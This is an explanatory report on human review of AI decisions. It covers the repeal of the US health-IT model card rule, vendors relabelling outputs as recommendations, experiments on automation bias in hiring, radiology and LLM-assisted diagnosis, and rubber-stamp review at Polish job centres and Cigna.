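Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states. Companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review raised the share to 84%. The blog post draws on reports of records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

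This approval queue treats the software's approvals and non-approvals differently. Reviewers changed 22 of 38 results, so they were not just confirming what the software had done. The figures don't show how often the software was wrong, because it may leave a request unapproved simply to pass it to a person. They also don't show how many of the 62 approvals a clinician would have refused.

The queue is also poor evidence of how a general oversight law affects vendors. Medicare runs the pilot, so the vendors may have built what their customer ordered. A customer of that size can also demand records. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. An employer with one vacancy and 400 applicants has much less power over its vendor.

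### A panel that the law specified

The clearest case of a legally specified review feature comes from US health-record software. The HTI-1 rule, issued by ONC (2024), the federal office that runs the certification programme for this software, made developers give users a set of "source attributes", also called a "model card", for predictive tools. Certification is voluntary, but developers with certified products support care at over 96% of US hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*.

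The rule's definition of a predictive tool, as quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert and a readmission risk score would both count. Developers didn't have to include such tools in certified software, but the duty applied if they did.

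From January 2025, each of these tools needed 31 source attributes. The table shows some of the attributes listed in the rule, with invented entries for an imaginary score that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Source attribute | Possible entry | Use to a nurse planning a discharge | Use to the committee that buys the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults leaving a general ward | Shows that the score doesn't suit a child | Shows whether the tool fits the hospital's patients |
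| Funding source | A health insurer | Very little | A reason to ask whose costs the tool is meant to reduce |
| Training data | 200,000 stays at four city hospitals | Little during a shift | A reason for a rural hospital to test the tool locally |
| Validation | Results from two other hospitals | Some idea of how far to trust a score | A figure to compare with the hospital's own results |
| Maintenance | The developer checks performance once a year | Very little | Shows what the hospital must monitor between checks |

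Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. The US list was specific enough for developers to know what to build, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can interpret an output but doesn't list what the screen must contain.

The display rule was much looser. According to HIMSS, the information had to be in plain language, but the developer could show it directly, put it behind a click, or link to another page. The nurse might see "readmission risk: 31%" by default and have to leave the patient's record to find the card. Most of the card describes the tool in general, so the nurse couldn't learn from it that this patient's last blood test was missing. The FDA's recommendations under Criterion 4 cover that kind of patient-specific information.

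Of the features covered here, the HTI-1 card is the one most clearly attributable to law. The rule named the card's items and set the date, and Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft. Citations, developers and funding sources were already on the earlier list. The rule's clearest contribution was to add items such as training data, validation and uses that the developer considered out of scope.

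### Why the agency dropped the model card

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model card along with many other certification requirements. ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency requirements had improved patient care (Healthcare Dive, 2025). The benefits it had looked for included hospitals removing deficient algorithms or testing a deployed one on local data. ONC added that transparency might not bring the savings and benefits it had once expected.

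ONC made the removal final on 26 October 2026, and the card and the risk-management duty end on 28 December 2026. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the wider changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination.

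The finding about clinicians is believable, especially since developers could put the card behind a link. But it isn't evidence about the benefits ONC had looked for. A committee, rather than a nurse on a night shift, removes a deficient algorithm from the hospital's system or tests it on last year's patients, and it might read the card once, before the purchase. Counting how often clinicians opened the card would miss that use.

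The lack of public evidence also means less than it seems to. The duty had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, and a hospital that read a card, disliked the training data and bought another product would have had little reason to announce it. ONC could have run a fairer test by asking a sample of hospital committees which tools they had rejected or tested because of a card, and how often they had found nothing useful in one.

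Still, a regulator that imposes a burden should be able to show a benefit, and supporters of the card had little evidence of one beyond signs of use. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide, reports that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format when they vet AI tools. This suggests that committees wanted the information, but it does not show that any patient received better care because of it.

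ONC's parent department expects the whole HTI-5 rule to save developers $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) also reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The model card is part of one revised criterion, so its removal accounts for only a small part of that saving.

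### How hospitals and others replied

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model card, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some said its real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The California Attorney General (2026) called the requirement one of the most significant federal guardrails on AI in health care and warned about unjust racial bias. A committee might suspect such bias from a description of the training data, even though a nurse can't see it in one patient's score.

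The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed improving the card instead. Developers would publish each version in machine-readable form so hospitals, insurers and accreditors could check it continuously. If a developer updated the readmission score, the hospital's system could flag the change and prompt a new test. This would suit committees much better than a page behind a link, but it would add costs for developers and still do little for the nurse.

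The developers' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the final rule in general terms while it was still studying the text. Its statement doesn't mention the model card, so it is weak evidence that the card was what developers most wanted removed.

Opposition did change other parts of the rule. ONC had planned to remove 34 criteria, including those on privacy and security, but kept the privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports a worry that small and rural providers had too little bargaining power to get security features written into their contracts. Gayed, who writes for investors and recommends a health-record vendor's shares in the same article, thinks ONC chose the right criteria to keep, since buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice.

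That distinction isn't convincing. A small hospital can't verify the data behind a readmission score either, and it has no more bargaining power over a model card than over encryption. ONC would do better to argue that encryption has well-established benefits and the model card doesn't.

Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because the agency doesn't examine software that meets Criterion 4 and the other conditions. For those tools, ONC is removing information that reviewers use while deferring to an agency that relies on those reviewers. Vendors of these tools must still show a basis for each recommendation, but not the full set of source attributes.

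ONC also weakened a check on whether people can use certified software safely. According to Gayed, it kept the requirement for "safety-enhanced design" but replaced laboratory testing with a declaration by the developer.

### What happens to the cards now

The repeal will provide some of the best evidence yet of why the feature exists. If developers keep publishing full cards in 2027, customer demand or fear of liability must be enough to sustain the practice. If they stop publishing the cards, or stop updating them when the models change, the law was the main reason they kept them up.

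*HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary, reports that Epic, a large health-record vendor, has promised to keep providing the documentation, but it doesn't link to the promise. Epic was among the companies that opposed the draft rule, so its decision to continue would suggest that the documentation costs less to maintain than it did to create, or that hospitals have come to expect it. It wouldn't show that Epic would have created the documentation without the law. Yesil mentions no similar promise from smaller developers, and no federal certification rule will require Epic to keep its promise.

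Hospitals can still put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for a new card with each model update. A hospital group with 40 sites could probably insist on this, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may have to accept the standard contract. Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record which alerts clinicians override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. These records would show much more about whether review was substantive than the model card, which never covered any of this.

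### Calling a decision a recommendation

A vendor can also respond to an oversight rule by changing the product so that the rule no longer applies. The simplest change is to the wording. A hiring tool might replace "reject" with "not recommended", and a credit bureau might remove the red "decline" label and send lenders the same score without it. Outsiders can't easily tell how often vendors do this to avoid a law, because changing a label leaves no public record of the reason.

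Whether a vendor benefits from calling an output a recommendation depends on what the law covers. The label did not help under the source-attribute rule, because the rule's definition expressly included recommendations. Selling the predictive tool separately would have helped more. Covington explains that the duty applied when a developer supplied the tool as part of certified software. A company could therefore sell a readmission score on its own without providing the card, even if the same nurse used the score for the same patients. This may help explain why, according to Gayed, ONC found that the duty affected a relatively limited group of developers.

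| Change to the product | Rule the vendor hopes to avoid | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring tool shows "not recommended" and the recruiter confirms | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Fails, because a human final decision doesn't change the system's purpose |
| The same change | GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | Fails unless the recruiter has actual influence on the result |
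| The credit bureau removes the "decline" label | The same GDPR limits, applied to the bureau | Fails if lenders still draw strongly on the score |
| The vendor sells the readmission score outside certified software | US source-attribute rule | Works, but has no purpose after 28 December |
| Software for doctors gives a recommendation with its basis, instead of an order | US device regulation | Can work if the software meets all four criteria |

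The change in the last row differs from the others because US law is meant to encourage it. If a vendor turns "start haemodialysis" into a recommendation and shows the guideline beside it, the doctor can check one against the other. Only adding "consider" before each instruction changes very little.

A hiring tool's default settings reveal more about how much human review it requires than its labels do. Suppose the screen lists 380 applicants as "not recommended", with every box already ticked and one button marked "confirm". The recruiter can reject them all as quickly as without a review step. If the boxes start empty and the recruiter has to open each file before ticking its box, the recruiter still has some real work to do, but this can also add up to 19 hours of reading, which the employer bought the tool to avoid.

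## Do reviewers catch AI errors in controlled experiments?

A recruiter who has to open all 380 files before rejecting anyone may still overlook the applicant whose foreign qualification the tool couldn't parse. Employers can rarely find such misses in their records, because nobody knows which scores were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can identify the AI's errors because they planted them or have a reliable answer to compare with. They can then count how many errors reviewers catch and, in the better designs, how many of the same cases people get right without AI.

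The comparison with unaided work matters because an AI system can make people more accurate overall and less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. In the experiments, reviewers corrected many wrong outputs, but where researchers made this comparison, reviewers usually did worse on those cases than people who had not seen the AI's answer.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the recruiter's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each to hire or lend to.

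The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid generously, but the average payment was only about €4 to €6.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, so a professional could see that an applicant had lost points for being a woman. The researchers also told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

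The professionals followed the fair AI and the biased, generic AI equally often, in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so the advice had only a modest influence. It still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women, and also against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

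Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system throughout. They disagreed with the AI nearly half the time, which would look like vigorous oversight in an employer's records, but their disagreements didn't cancel out the discriminatory part of the advice. Their own preferences among applicants also affected their choices, about as much with either AI as without one.

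The generic AI's advice was discriminatory, but it predicted who would do well with 91–92% accuracy, against 84.5% for the fair version. Because the professionals' pay depended on that performance, the experiment tested whether people would correct for unfairness when doing so could lower their own pay, which is slightly different from testing whether they catch errors. A recruiter with a bonus for quick, successful hires may face the same choice.

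Thirteen of the participants volunteered for interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no wish to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. They were more willing to let AI analyse data than guide a decision, and they trusted it least with soft information from an interview.

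Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest a cause that isn't visible in the choice data. A recruiter may notice that the tool penalises women and have a working "override" button, yet still think that overriding the tool for that reason isn't part of the job. The AI Act requires employers to give overseers authority, and an account permission to override the tool is only part of that.

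The Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends clearer rules for overriding the AI, monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experiment supports the conclusion but didn't test any of these recommendations.

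### Clinicians reading knee scans

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) presents a medical result as an example of the AI Act's awareness duty failing. In a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help. The figure is correct, but readers can easily mistake this share of errors for the chance that a clinician follows a wrong diagnosis.

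Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed the same 200 patients twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. They used a magnetic resonance scan and the patient's history to judge the state of the anterior cruciate ligament, which helps hold the knee together and often tears in sport. The correct answer came from what surgeons later found or, for patients who had no surgery, from a panel of three senior specialists. The AI made enough errors that none had to be planted.

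With the AI's help, overall accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so errors fell from roughly 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those 290 errors (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer when working without it. Wang and colleagues also published the full breakdown of right and wrong answers, so readers can calculate how clinicians did on the scans that the AI misread.

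| | Scans the AI got right | Scans the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings | 91% | 9% |
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

Clinicians therefore overruled a wrong AI about two times in three, which is much better than you would infer from the 45.5% figure. But they would have done better on those scans without the AI. The AI got ten times as many scans right as wrong, so a hospital would still accept the tradeoff, though a patient whose scan it misread would not.

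Some of the 132 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who read the same scan twice don't always give the same answer. In 0.8% of all readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong. Ordinary inconsistency must also have produced some changes from right to wrong, and the 132 errors include those.

Doctors without sports medicine training improved the most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, and their average time per scan fell from 16 seconds to 9. The specialists improved only from 96.5% to 98.2% and hardly sped up. Most likely, many non-specialists used the AI's diagnosis in place of part of their own reading, which was reasonable given how accurate the system was. If so, their review added less in the cases where it was needed.

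These clinicians had received much of what Article 14 requires. The researchers explained how the AI had performed in earlier tests, showed examples of its mistakes, told participants not to rely on it completely, and displayed a confidence level with each diagnosis. They later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. The clinicians knew that such systems make errors and that people over-rely on them, but they couldn't tell when they had over-relied on the AI themselves.

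### Language-model advice with planted errors

The knee-scan AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence level. A language model also gives fluent reasons for its answer, which could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

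Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the rest could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

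Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice averages include three cases where the advice was sound, so they understate the drop in accuracy on the other cases. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, top-diagnosis accuracy on those cases would have fallen by about 29 points.

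The trial shows that training did not fully protect these doctors from flawed AI advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial can't show that training is useless, because no untrained doctors took part. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done worse than they would have done alone, or they may only have missed the benefit of good advice.

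Other experiments do include an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

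Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez discusses, 50 doctors worked through complex cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why the doctors gained so little from the model. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

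Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a subsequent trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors receive AI training or work with the model more collaboratively. Missing the AI's errors and rejecting its correct advice both matter when judging a review feature. If a screen made doctors suspicious of everything, they would catch more errors but lose much of the benefit of the AI.

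### Explanations

Article 14 and Criterion 4 are both based on the assumption that people review an output better if they can see the reasons for it. Support for this was mixed in the best recent test in these sources. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

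Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The table gives the share of cases in which radiologists' answers matched the model's. For the list, it counts only the top diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | Match when the model was right | Match when the model was wrong |
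|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A list of five diagnoses with short justifications | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when visible reasoning is compared with a list, but not when it is compared with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists who read the full reasoning gave the same wrong answer as the model about as often as those who read almost none. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept correct answers.

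Part of the gain also came from the model, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The reasoning no longer made a significant difference in cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, although it still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for correctness. Each format had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and the step-by-step version was wrong in only four cases, so the results for wrong answers could change in a larger study.

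The result for lists is more striking, and it casts doubt on the FDA's earlier preference for lists over single recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete to doctors, so they choose from it and stop looking for others. If they are right, the kidney specialist's list of four treatments could likewise keep the specialist from considering a different treatment that a patient needs.

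Other kinds of explanation have also had mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made people's simulated parole decisions fairer. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which includes justified agreement. In the Joint Research Centre study, by contrast, the professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, even though the screen showed precisely how gender affected each grade.

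Sánchez hypothesises that explanations help when reviewers can check them quickly. Radiologists can quickly check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning takes about as much work as making the diagnosis. Similarly, the recruiter could check "qualification not recognised" in seconds but would have to read the whole file to check "limited evidence of strategic leadership". The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

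### Confidence scores

In the knee-scan experiment, each AI diagnosis came with a confidence level, based on how often the AI had been right in earlier tests with output in the same range. Clinicians did very well when the AI was nearly certain in either direction. In part of the middle range, they were less accurate with the AI than without it, even though the screen showed that the AI was unsure.

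Wang and colleagues therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but no clinician used such a system, and they calculated the figure by recombining answers from the two rounds. In a real clinic, doctors would soon learn that a missing diagnosis meant a hard case. That might encourage them to read carefully, but it might also make the displayed diagnoses look more certain than they are.

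A hiring tool could do something similar by withholding a score when the parser fails on a qualification. The recruiter would then have to read that file to place the applicant. This works only if the tool can detect the failure. Confidence scores have the same weakness, because a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment, on hiring, but the recruiter's tool could have made its planted errors. Ninety-three people, 90% of them full-time students, played HR professionals filling two jobs, one in marketing and one running a psychosocial facility. For each job, a dashboard scored ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated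 another because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

The control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants needed to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

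The error warning led to more checking overall, but the reminder of responsibility did not, even though that group reported feeling more responsible. In the first task, people who had read the warning clicked an average of 22 times within the most detailed pages, compared with 15 in the responsibility group and 12 in the control group. However, according to the paper's table, the warned group spent less time on applicants' overview pages in that task than the control group did (121 seconds compared with 234).

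Participants who opened more of the applicants' pages, and spent longer on them, also chose more of the suitable applicants, with moderate correlations ranging from 0.28 to 0.49. Conscientious people might both check more and judge better, so this doesn't prove that making someone open a page improves the decision. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, but the results from the knee-scan clinicians showed that such ratings can be unreliable.

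A sentence about errors had more effect than a sentence about the law, which is useful for vendors to know. An employer that responds to Article 22 by reminding recruiters of their legal duty may make them feel responsible without getting them to check more. Kupfer and colleagues also found that people spent less time on the dashboard's overview when it showed an overall matching score than when it showed a coarser five-point rating, and they recommend presenting less aggregated data.

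Warnings have worked less well with working professionals. The Joint Research Centre warned users of its generic AI about discrimination, but they followed its recommendations as often as other users followed those of the fair AI. The knee-scan researchers also warned their clinicians, but had no unwarned group to show how much the warning helped. None of these warnings identified which outputs were likely to be wrong. A flag on an individual file would, so vendors could still have good reason to build one despite the weak results for general warnings.

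### Deciding before seeing the advice

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer gives reviewers something to compare it with, but these experiments provide little direct evidence that this helps. Sánchez describes well-judged reliance on AI as including both this step and verifying any disagreement, and presents this description as a framework, not a finding.

Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion makes people harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Spitzer and colleagues refer to research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but barely helped if they came later. Whether deciding first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong. With the knee-scan AI, that happened in over 10% of readings, while the AI turned a correct answer into a wrong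 one in under 2%. Making those clinicians decide first might have prevented some of the 132 errors but lost many of the 833 corrections.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading. The radiologists couldn't defer to the AI in their first reading, but the AI was also an extra reader, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the radiologists' first reading independent.

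### Evidence that AI and people do well together

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters corrected some bias in an AI's recommendations. It scored shortlists on gender balance, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the score rose to 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. This is a better result than the Joint Research Centre's, and it shows that human review can reduce discrimination as well as add to it. Shortlists that recruiters made by manual search alone were still slightly fairer, at 0.813. The fairest results came when recruiters reviewed the AI's list and then searched manually.

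In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

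An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. An "approve" or "override" button doesn't help readers catch an omission, because the screen shows no output for them to question.

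Yet in the largest trial, which involved real patients, AI support improved cancer detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme, who were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, a difference that chance could explain). Sánchez adds that the reading workload fell by 44%.

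This is strong evidence for using that system in that way. It counters the fear that radiologists would come to depend on AI so much that screening got worse. It is also a reason not to treat the laboratory figures as a forecast, since a clinic would soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

But the trial doesn't isolate what human review adds, because it compared two whole workflows. In the AI group, the software sorted the examinations by risk, sending low- and intermediate-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers. The two workflows therefore differed in the number of readers, which cases got extra attention and what information was on the screen.

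The trial did not compare radiologists using AI with the AI alone. Suppose 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer and screening found about 805 of them. The AI alone might have found 770, with radiologists catching another 35. Or it might have found 860, with radiologists wrongly dismissing 55. The published result would be the same in both cases, even though human review would save lives in the first and lead to deaths in the second. The radiologists may also have prevented many false alarms, which would be a large benefit even if they found no additional cancers.

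To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know the AI's verdict on each examination before a radiologist saw it, and what the radiologist changed. The Swedish trial was designed to test whether AI could safely improve screening, whereas a human-oversight mandate raises the opposite question of what the human contributes to the AI.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Planted errors are far more common than most real ones. They affected three of the six cases in the ChatGPT trial and three of every ten applicants in the student experiment. If a hiring tool badly misjudges one applicant in 100, a recruiter will see about four such errors in 400 files and may go 150 files without seeing one. Frequent errors may make participants more alert than the recruiter would be, so experiments could overstate how often people catch errors. They could also understate it if researchers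 plant errors that are unusually hard to see.

A few euros of prize money in an experiment can't reproduce the pressure of a real decision, where a wrong answer can injure a patient or deprive an applicant of a job. Real stakes might make a doctor check more carefully. They might also make deferring to the AI safer for the doctor than disagreeing, since someone who rejects a correct recommendation may have to explain why. Sánchez notes that a clinician could face liability for following wrong advice or for disregarding correct advice.

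Participants reviewing written cases also have only the text, so they can't resolve doubts as they would at work. A doctor can normally repeat an examination, order a test or ask a colleague, and a recruiter can phone an applicant about an unfamiliar degree. On the other hand, some participants had more time than many employees get. The doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes for each case, and the radiologists who saw GPT-4's explanations had no time limit.

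The largest omission from these experiments is probably experience with the particular tool. Most of these professionals were trained in their work, but they used an unfamiliar system for a short time and rarely learned which of its outputs had been wrong. Over several months, staff who receive feedback might discover that the tool fails on foreign degrees and start checking them. Their skills might also decline. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. That study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, but a one-day experiment couldn't have detected such a decline.

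Evidence from real consultations suggests that doctors may not copy AI as readily as laboratory results imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot and others didn't. A classifier trained to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, but the results would look the same if the doctors had barely read them. The researchers also didn't plant errors in real patients' care, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

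## What happens to required review in everyday work?

People who review software's results for a living may face hundreds a day, under a manager who counts how many they review, whereas people in experiments review only a few dozen. At Polish job centres and the US health insurer Cigna, the rules left the decision to a person, but reviewers let nearly all of the software's results stand.

### Job centres in Poland

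From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, explains that the software scored 24 pieces of information about each person, some from registration and the rest from an interview with fixed answers. The profile was meant as advice, and a clerk could change it before approving it.

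Clerks changed the software's profile of a person in less than 1% of cases, according to official data cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share below 4%.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks were reluctant to overrule the software even though they were critical of it. The software's accuracy may explain part of the low rate, but clerks' agreement with it can't explain all of it.

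The rate also misses some of what clerks did. HIIG reports that many treated the computer as the real decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could change a profile by choosing a different interview answer and then accepting the result, which would appear in the records as agreement. Clerks therefore had more influence than the official figure suggests, but nobody could check how they used it.

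Clerks could not correct the design of the scoring system. Internal ministry documents show that officials had calibrated the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two. A clerk who saw one person at a time couldn't notice this quota, and the ministry kept the scoring rules confidential until a court case forced it to publish them.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, mainly because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data the tool could use. The ruling didn't depend on whether the clerks were really making the decisions. The government scrapped the system in December 2019.

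### Claims denied in bulk at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed some of these refusals in batches. Software first flagged claims that didn't match Cigna's list of tests and procedures accepted for particular diagnoses. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials at a time took only 10 seconds.

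According to internal records, doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system, known as PxDx, was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is simpler than the AI tools that recent laws are aimed at, but the doctor with a batch of 50 denials is in much the same position as the recruiter with one button for 380 rejections.

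Cigna's own figures suggest why it didn't want a slower review. In 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. According to former executives, an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If the review had been more than a formality, each refusal would have cost more than it saved, and Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test.

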